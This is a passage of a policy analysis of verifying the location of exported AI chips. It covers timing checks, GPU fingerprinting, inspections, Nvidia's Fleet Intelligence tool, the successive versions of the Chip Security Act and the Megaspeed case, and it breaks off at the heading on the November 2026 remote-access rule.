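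Finally, timing methods have limited precision. IAPS puts their accuracy at anywhere from 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET for a best case of about 20 miles (32 km). This hardly matters in Tokyo, which is more than 1,000 km from China. A reply to a landmark there can take over 6 milliseconds before the circle of possible locations includes any Chinese territory. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, and a 3-millisecond reply to a landmark there would leave much of Guangxi, in southern China, inside the circle.

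Timing is also too coarse to detect short moves within a country. It cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city, even if an American company runs one and a Chinese company runs the other. It would not help much with the H200s that BIS has licensed for China either, because timing from a landmark might show that a chip was still near Shanghai, but not that Tencent still had it.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

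Tee and Happel propose to deal with key theft by identifying a chip from its physical quirks. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips that affect how they behave, and a thief should find that behavior much harder to copy than a stored key.

The method has the many small processing blocks in an Nvidia GPU compete, over many rounds, to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each block records the value it reads, which reflects the order in which the blocks reached the counter. That order differs from chip to chip, so the full list of values is the chip's fingerprint.

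If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could save it and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which changes which competitors race and how long each one waits, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and keep the results. A landmark would later send the chip a seed it had not used before and compare the fingerprint and reply time with the expected values.

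Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent. In a separate test of eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

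This is a good result for a first attempt, but the test was small, and a working system would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips. At the single-run error rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 1,200 wrong matches in every round of checks. Tee and Happel say that telling many more chips apart would probably require more runs. They also don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or a change in temperature.

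The bigger difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total time before it can work out the distance. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, the error would be 29 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 km at the speed of light. To keep the error within the 450 km of the Singapore example, the landmark would need a figure for the running time accurate to about one part in a thousand. An owner who ran the program slightly faster could move the chip farther away without increasing the total time. Tee and Happel recognise this risk, but their experiment tested whether they could identify a chip, not whether they could locate one.

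Registration would also take the manufacturer about an hour and 40 minutes per chip before sale, because weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, with eight runs for each, as in the experiment. That might be acceptable for a chip that costs $30,000. Chips already sold couldn't be checked this way unless their owners brought them in to register.

For now, fingerprinting might be more useful for on-site inspections, where there is no need to measure the server's distance. An inspector could use a fingerprint to confirm that the server contains the chip the manufacturer sold.

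### Inspections and other methods

In an October 2026 report, Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared ways to locate a chip. They judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an enforcer must be able to confirm the answer, tell a permitted place from a forbidden one, trust the result even when the owner is trying to cheat, and repeat the check later.

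Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate enough or could not be verified. Avellar and Grunewald rated a slightly different list for effectiveness, choosing methods that BIS or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
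|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Yes | High |
| Ping-based verification | A landmark times a signed reply | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chosen chips to an inspector | No | High |
| Video inspection | An auditor watches by camera | No | Medium |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a record of the owner's machines | No | Not rated |
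| GPS | Satellite signals give a position | No | Not rated |
| Network-based location | Nearby networks suggest a position | No | Not rated |
| Export documents | An auditor follows the paperwork | Not reviewed | Low |

GPS is the most precise of the remote methods, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres, but it is not much use against smugglers. IAPS says that somebody can fake the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals often don't get through the walls of a data centre. Nearby phone masts or wifi routers can also locate a chip, to within 50 to 500 metres in cities by IAPS's estimate, but smugglers can manipulate these public networks too.

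Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video inspection. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera around the data centre while an auditor gives directions. The video could be AI-generated, so the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The cameras could also sign their footage to show which device recorded it. These steps make the video harder to fake, but the owner still controls the building and what is in front of the camera.

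CSET and IAPS disagree most about mail-in inspections. In the IAPS version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline is meant to leave the owner too little time to bring a chip back from China. Data centres already swap out broken GPUs, and BIS could lend replacements while it examines the originals.

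Random sampling is good at catching large-scale diversion. If a buyer has diverted half its chips, five requests have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. For a similar chance, BIS would need about 30 requests if the buyer has diverted a tenth of its chips, and about 300 if it has diverted one in a hundred.

But an owner might send in a replica, or a different chip with a new label. These risks, which Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, may explain why CSET found the method insecure. Embassy staff could reduce them by switching the chip on and requesting a signed reply from it, but this would require more equipment and training than checking a serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

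Physical inspection passes CSET's security test even though the Super Micro defendants allegedly set out to fool inspectors with replicas. Its success depends on what the inspector does on arrival. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines work, looking for signs of tampering on labels, and comparing the staff present with a list of names submitted in advance, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Serial numbers would only narrow the search, and a signed reply from a working chip would confirm its identity. An inspection like that combines both methods that CSET approved and would expose a warehouse of dummy servers within minutes.

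The inspector also needs to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of what exporters shipped under licence, but these are running totals and don't show what is in each building today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could extend this requirement to other data centres.

BIS doesn't have enough people to visit every large data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors who could visit sites, hold video sessions, and check that exporters investigate their customers properly. No such scheme exists yet. It would need to address a conflict of interest, because an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case allegedly was. Accreditation might remove the worst firms,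 but it would be safer for BIS to assign the auditor than to let the audited company choose.

The nuclear comparison also shows how inspections can fail. The IAEA once relied heavily on inspecting the facilities that governments declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It has since based its inspections on a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors who visit only declared addresses are similarly unlikely to find chips kept elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that chip inspections should also be one part of a larger system.

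Most of these methods work better together. Ping-based checks could run all the time, a suspicious result could lead to a video session or a request to return some chips, and inspectors could investigate in person if doubts remained. Feldgoise sees physical inspection as a useful supplement to ping-based checks, especially for following up leads, though ping-based checks did better in CSET's cost modelling. He recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

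### What Nvidia has built

Critics have often called location checks impractical. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in 2025, argued that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

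Nvidia's own products make that position hard to defend. In May 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the company had acknowledged it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location and setup. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather such data. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It is meant to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, which is the basic idea behind ping-based verification. Avellar and Grunewald say a rudimentary version of this timing method has already worked on H100s.

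Nvidia may have gone further in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said the company could implement the bill's safeguards. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, but its reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the interview, which appeared on 12 November. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm Foster's account. His recollection is weak evidence on its own because he wants the bill to pass.

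In early October, the magazine asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help against smuggling. The company avoided the question and replied that governments and journalists had found only insignificant diversion, according to the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026) in *NVIDIA*.

On 30 November, less than two months later, Nvidia presented the same software as a way to fight smuggling. It announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

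Nvidia's software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and uses data from the servers as well as communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia has not given a start date for the worldwide requirement (Voltgrid News).

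This is strong evidence that chip makers can estimate where their chips are. But Nvidia has not yet shown that the system works when the owner is trying to beat it. Customers who chose to install Fleet Intelligence before November presumably had little to hide. It also covers only 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 from Nvidia.

Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would run the landmarks used to check its own customers and loses sales whenever it finds a problem with a customer. BIS could reduce that conflict by running some landmarks itself or by paying an independent company to run them.

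The new requirement applies to cloud companies, so it is a reasonable response to a case like Megaspeed. It would do less to stop the small shell companies that Grunewald and Fist considered the main smuggling route in 2024, because those companies have no data centre in which to install the software and may never deal with Nvidia.

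## Requiring location checks by law

Nvidia chose to require some customers to use its location software, and it can drop that requirement. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a legal condition of exporting AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster and six other members from both parties (U.S. House, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its supporters have since rewritten it several times, mostly in ways that give the Commerce Department more time and discretion. On 9 December 2026 it was part of the annual defence bill but not yet law.

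### How the Act would work

The May 2025 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), covers chips and computers under control-list entries 3A090 and 4A090 and two parallel entries for similar products. Later versions leave out chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. That would exempt gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, even though that card needs a licence for export to China.

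In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), as an amendment to the defence bill. Commerce would first study the available methods and tell Congress which ones it plans to require. It would then write a regulation, after which every covered chip would need a chip security mechanism when exported. The mechanism could be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, so long as it allows "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

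The amendment's examples include periodic on-site audits, ping-based location verification, and periodic statements in which a trusted company confirms that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls these statements attestations, but they come from the company and are not messages signed by a chip. Only a company that keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal can make such a statement. Microsoft could probably vouch for chips in a data centre it runs in Ireland, but Super Micro could not have vouched for the servers it sold to Company-1, because it no longer controlled them.

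Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a yearly statement from Microsoft but require pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) calls for a "trusted" landmark server but doesn't specify whether Nvidia, BIS or somebody else would run it.

Suppose a chip in Malaysia stops responding to location checks. The companies responsible get a reasonable time to find out why and repair the mechanism. If they still can't confirm that the chip has stayed out of the destinations of concern, they may have to tell BIS. They may also have to report any sign of tampering. BIS can then check who owns the chip and where it is. It can also keep a register of every covered chip's location and end user, and demand this information from anyone who designed, made, sold, distributed or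 guarded the chip. Breaking these rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act.

The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad wouldn't need a location-checking mechanism unless they moved again, and a smuggler moving one is unlikely to install the software first.

### What changed between versions

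| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | Several, including audits and pings | Several, including audits, company statements and pings |
| Reports to BIS | Required if a licence holder has credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Required if a check cannot rule out diversion to a destination of concern | Commerce may require them in the same circumstances |
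| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report only if it obtained "credible information" that something was wrong, so a seller who asked no questions might never have to report. An August 2025 amendment (U.S. House, 2025) kept this duty in almost the same words. The duty would also not have covered many sales to Malaysia before November 2026, because those sellers generally had no licence.

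By March 2026, the committee's version of the Chip Security Act required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, so a missing response was enough to trigger one (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If Commerce had required pings under that rule in 2024, someone would have had to report Company-1's silent servers to BIS.

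However, the newer wording covers fewer kinds of diversion. If a university in Kuala Lumpur secretly passed its chips to a front company across town, the May 2025 bill would have required a licence holder who knew about it to tell BIS. The March 2026 version requires no report until the chips may have gone to a destination of concern, by which time they could be in Shenzhen. It is also unclear whether the newer wording covers a licensed H200 that Tencent passes to another Chinese user, because that chip reached China legally.

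The June amendment weakened the duty again. The March version says the final regulation "includes" a reporting requirement, and the June one says it "may include" one. This gives BIS, which also approves chip sales, a lot of discretion. It could require checks on every exported chip without requiring anyone to report the failures to it.

The June wording also sets longer deadlines. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to finish its study, until late September to propose a regulation and until the end of the year to complete it. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require them. If signed on the same date, the May 2025 bill would have required location checks by the end of June 2027 and stronger mechanisms by the end of 2029.

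Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, thinks these deadlines are far too long, but notes that they are maximums and Commerce could move faster. At Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, smugglers divert about 140,000 chips every six months. Checks would have stopped only some of those, so the extra half-year would let fewer than 140,000 additional chips through. A year is reasonable for writing a regulation and taking public comments, but harder to justify for developing the software, since Nvidia already has some in use.

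The Act's wording on technology could cause further delay. The first mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A literal reading would exclude a method that becomes practical six months later, such as an improved version of Tee and Happel's fingerprints. Commerce might then have to wait until the later round of stronger mechanisms to require it.

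### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The day before, FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the Act, had urged members to vote for it (*Action Alert*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praised the Act for putting location verification into practice (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), but the approved text lets Commerce choose audits instead.

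Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga said in the committee's statement that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help. This is consistent with Rehman's assumption, but it doesn't show who asked for which change.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated in May that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulation, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention staff to investigate chips that fail a check.

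The office also found that the bill's mandates would cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate. This estimate leaves out most of what chip makers would pay for. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so under budget law a new condition on a licence is not a mandate. The office therefore did not count the cost to licensed exporters of building and running the checks. It did count the cost of answering BIS's requests for information, which also falls on companies without licences.

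In July the Act's supporters moved to add it to the defence bill along with two other chip measures. The Chinese government objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so adding a measure to it can avoid what might otherwise be a long wait for a vote. This year's bill has been unusually contentious. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason.

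The chip measures gained momentum after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress last week that he had not shared sensitive information. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

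The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require businesses to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They write that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

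McGuire said the equipment measure was softer than the original. The tracking measure may have changed too, so the text Congress votes on could differ from the June amendment. The most important wording is whether Commerce "shall" or "may" require reports of failed checks.

The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Both chambers then had to hold a final vote before the bill could go to the president. A House vote was possible that week.

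### Choices the Act leaves to Commerce

Commerce would have to decide how much choice to give companies over the method. A single method would be simpler to enforce and would produce results that BIS could compare across countries. But pings don't work in a data centre that stays off the internet, and if smugglers learned to beat the one required method, they could do so everywhere. Allowing several methods deals with both problems, though companies would tend to ask for the cheapest. A yearly statement costs much less than an audit but is easier to get wrong or falsify.

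Feldgoise favours letting companies choose any method that meets CSET's four criteria. Company statements would be unlikely to meet them, because BIS could not independently confirm the statements. Commerce could still accept them from companies with good records and send inspectors to a random sample of their data centres.

Rehman objects that an owner might be able to predict the "periodic" audits the Act calls for, and says inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with replicas before an audit. But "periodic" describes how often inspectors come, not how much warning they give, so Commerce could require several unannounced visits a year under the Act as written.

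Even surprise visits could have failed in the Malaysian case, because the chips were in the data centre until the broker moved them. The best protection against this is to keep checking after the first visit, which pings can do cheaply.

Commerce must also decide who keeps the data. Chip makers could hold the location records and tell BIS only about failures. This would keep most customers' information from the government, but BIS would have to trust companies to report on their own customers. BIS could instead hold the register of locations and end users. Its analysts could then compare a buyer's chips with intelligence about the buyer's owners, which no chip maker can do. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, but every version of the Act leaves it optional.

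A complete register would also be a valuable target for foreign spies, because it would show where most of the world's AI computing power is. Some countries restrict what data can leave their territory, and the June amendment requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in those countries. As a compromise, chip makers could keep the routine records and send BIS all the records for any buyer with several failed checks.

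Finally, Commerce could waive the requirements. Under the June amendment, it would have to find that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. It would also have to consult three other departments and give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice. The stricter conditions make it hard to waive the checks just because a chip maker complains, though Commerce could get much the same result by choosing weak mechanisms.

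### Untested technology and new security risks

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the requirements are untested is weaker now than in March because of what Nvidia has since deployed. The Act also requires only techniques that are already feasible, and Commerce could fall back on audits, which the CAIS Action Fund suggests for offline data centres.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues more broadly that the technology is ready. It says smugglers repeatedly and falsely claim that chips are going to a permitted country because exporters have no technical means of checking. That description matches the indictments, but the paper's assurance that existing products can stop smugglers deserves more caution, because GeoComply sells location technology and could profit from a legal requirement to use it.

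The association still has a point, because Nvidia hasn't shown that its software can withstand cheating. The June amendment requires Commerce to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale, but only in the later study of stronger mechanisms, up to two years after the Act becomes law. The first study covers the cost of installing mechanisms, so Commerce could choose the first ones without knowing how cheaply a smuggler could defeat them. It would be better to hire people to attack the candidate mechanisms during the first study, and the amendment doesn't prevent that.

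The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more worried about hackers. In *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, it warns that the required mechanisms could make American chips less secure. Software that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. If millions of chips run the same software, one flaw could affect all of them, and a hacker who took over the update system might reach every customer at once.

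The risk depends on what the software can do. A program that only signs a random number and sends it back has little access to the owner's work, but one that can also change settings or shut the chip down would be far more dangerous if misused. Audits need no new software on the chip, so a military laboratory or a bank could reasonably ask for them instead.

The drafters have responded to some of this. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when choosing stronger mechanisms, and later versions added cybersecurity. Under the July 2025 draft, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the wording had changed to "meaningfully undermine", which would allow a small loss of security.

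### Kill switches and foreign customers

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The May 2025 bill didn't require one, but it directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that smugglers had acquired, which could include slowing them down or turning them off. It also called for a study of ways to verify what a chip is computing. The June 2026 amendment mentions neither.

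The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment both say that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But these clauses don't forbid kill switches, and the June amendment says Commerce would keep its other powers under the Export Control Reform Act. A customer in Abu Dhabi therefore couldn't fairly conclude that the US government will never ask for a kill switch. Banning them would be more reassuring, but it would also give up a possible tool against chips already in China.

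CSIS argues that even a limited requirement could make customers trust American companies less, and it cites the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that officials with legal authority could listen in. Few people wanted to buy a phone with a built-in way for the US government to hear their calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption by forging a 16-bit check value, which took at most about 65,000 tries. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

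A location check is much less intrusive than the Clipper chip, which would have let officials hear what people said. A timed reply reveals only a chip's identity and its maximum distance from a server. But Clipper is a good warning about mandates that a determined user can get round. Such a mandate intrudes on honest customers without catching the people the government most wants to catch.

CSIS's other, more recent example is from 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China to comply with US rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The Act had not passed and the H20 was not required to have a location check, so the proposal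 alone was enough to cause Nvidia trouble.

This is only weak evidence of what other customers would do. The Chinese government already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the Act gave it a convenient reason to criticise Nvidia's. A cloud company in Malaysia or France has different interests. It might accept a location check if that were a condition of getting the best chips quickly, particularly if it has nothing to hide.

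The Act's supporters hope to offer foreign customers easier access to chips in exchange for location checks. The May 2025 bill says checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend looser rules for chips that have the mechanisms but would not have to adopt them. Customers would therefore have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would get easier access. Congress could make the offer more attractive by promising faster licences to buyers whose chips pass, and the July 2025 draft suggested something similar for chips with stronger mechanisms.

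A law might even help Nvidia keep its customers. If only Nvidia requires location software, a reluctant customer can look for another American supplier that doesn't, but a law would also cover AMD. It would not cover Huawei, so the risk to American sales depends on how good Chinese chips become and how many China can spare for export. Nvidia's rule for foreign neoclouds should soon give better evidence than either of CSIS's examples, because it will show whether customers outside China leave when a chip maker asks where their chips are.

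## Establishing who uses a chip and for what

If every chip in a Singapore data centre responded to its landmark server on time, BIS would know that the chips were near Singapore, but not whether an American university or a Chinese military contractor was using them. CSIS used this example to argue against the Chip Security Act. It is the strongest argument against relying on location, because it would apply even if the checks were cheap, accurate and impossible to fake.

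### Why location does not reveal use

The argument rests on three premises: the controls exist to keep computing power from particular users and uses, anyone with a good network connection can use a chip from another country, and a chip's location stays the same no matter who owns it, rents it or runs jobs on it. If all three are true, every exported chip could pass a location check while restricted companies used as many of them as they could afford.

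The premises are true, but the conclusion applies only to chips that stay where they should. A little probability shows why. An official who wants to know whether a buyer is breaking the rules can use this formula:

odds of a violation after a pass = odds before × (chance that a violator passes ÷ chance that an honest buyer passes)

Suppose 10 of 100 data centres in Singapore secretly serve a restricted company. All 100 pass a location check, so the probability that a data centre that passes serves the company is still 1 in 10, and the official has learned nothing. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 buyers have shipped their chips to China. If a smuggler has a 5 per cent chance of faking a pass and an honest buyer has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the probability that a buyer who passes is a smuggler falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 170.

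| Violation | Where the chip is | Would a location check help? |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary ships chips to China without a licence | China | Yes |
| A front company for a Chinese buyer runs chips in Malaysia | The approved site | No |
| A restricted company rents chips in Malaysia through a front tenant | The approved site | No |
| A licensed buyer in China lets a military laboratory use its H200s | The approved site | No |
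| A licensed buyer in China passes its H200s to another company | Perhaps the same city | Only if the chips move far enough |

A front tenant is a company that rents computing power in its own name for somebody else. It is easier to run than a smuggling operation because it needs no warehouse, shipper or false customs form.

The number of rows exaggerates the argument, though, because a check that dealt only with the first row would still deal with most of the documented diversion. The US prosecutions in the Super Micro case and the smaller cases all concern chips allegedly bound for China, as does Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

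The argument would get stronger if location checks worked. A Chinese company that could no longer buy smuggled chips would have more reason to rent them abroad. Renting would still be better for the US than smuggling. The US has no practical way to get a chip back once it is in a server room in Shenzhen, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut the customer off and usually keeps records of who paid and for how long.

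### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch AI's list of cases, raises nearly all of these problems. C4ADS cites press reports that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. That is about $34,000 for each of the 136,000 chips it imported, including the servers.

Megaspeed began as a Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese computer-games business. The Thai news site Thairath Online reports that about five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 Huang's company sold the business on to a shell company in Singapore. The shell's owner, Tan Yong Pong, is Singaporean and now runs Megaspeed as its chief executive. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official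 cloud partner.

The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China took effect that same month. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the sale was a sham. On paper, Megaspeed has had a Singaporean owner ever since. Tom's Hardware, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that records still traced its ownership to shell companies run from Shanghai. C4ADS says more cautiously that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

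Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. Its imports came to about 800 times that, and it has not explained who paid for them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that the company's review of Megaspeed had raised no "red flags", even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. That finding is hard to defend, because BIS's published list of warning signs includes a customer with little or no business background.

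US officials became suspicious well before Nvidia stopped selling. BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware, found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed around the same time, and that BIS asked for a much broader set in May 2025. Officials also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold, according to another Tom's Hardware article.

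Electricity use makes that kind of comparison fairly easy. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 136,000 such chips would need around 170 megawatts before cooling. The roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find would fill about 6,000 servers and need more than 60 megawatts. A company can hide that many servers in crates, but it needs a very large electricity supply to run them.

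Nvidia's inspectors had the same problem with crated servers. Jensen Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors see all of its boxes, and Teter then put the company on a no-sale list.

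The date of that decision is in doubt. Earlier accounts say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025 and told Huang at once, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which analyses the interview transcript. Huang had told senators that he had only just learned why Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. Also in October, Senator Cotton's office asked the Commerce Department in a letter to investigate Megaspeed's ownership.

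The block may not have worked, either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off. If Teter's date is right, some of those imports may have arrived before the block. Nvidia also sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a block works only if all of them know about it and comply.

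Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed broke US law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export controls. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and police in Singapore are looking into possible breaches of local law. The public still doesn't know where the missing chips are, who ultimately owns Megaspeed or where its money came from.

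### What a location check would have shown

Timed checks could have settled the question about the missing chips much sooner. Megaspeed's chips would have begun to reply as staff installed them. If all 136,000 had eventually replied from Malaysia or its neighbours, suspicion of smuggling would have largely disappeared. If 50,000 had not replied after a month, that would have been consistent with Huang's account of slow installation. A year without replies would have been hard to explain, and BIS could have demanded to see the chips while there was still time to stop later shipments.

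The same checks would have shown nothing about Megaspeed's owners. If its ultimate parent was in China, nearly every sale to it after 17 November 2023 needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Ownership therefore matters for almost all of the 136,000 chips, while smuggling could involve about 50,000 at most. Someone could have asked who owned Megaspeed in November 2023, before it had imported most of the chips.

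Location checks also would not have shown what the chips were used for. According to a news report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Megaspeed leases Nvidia chips at many Southeast Asian sites to Alibaba. Nvidia's spokesperson said in the report that Megaspeed's services were a permitted kind of cloud business and that it had no Chinese shareholders. If both statements are true, Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, was using a great many restricted chips without breaking any export rule.

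### The November 2026 rule on remote access

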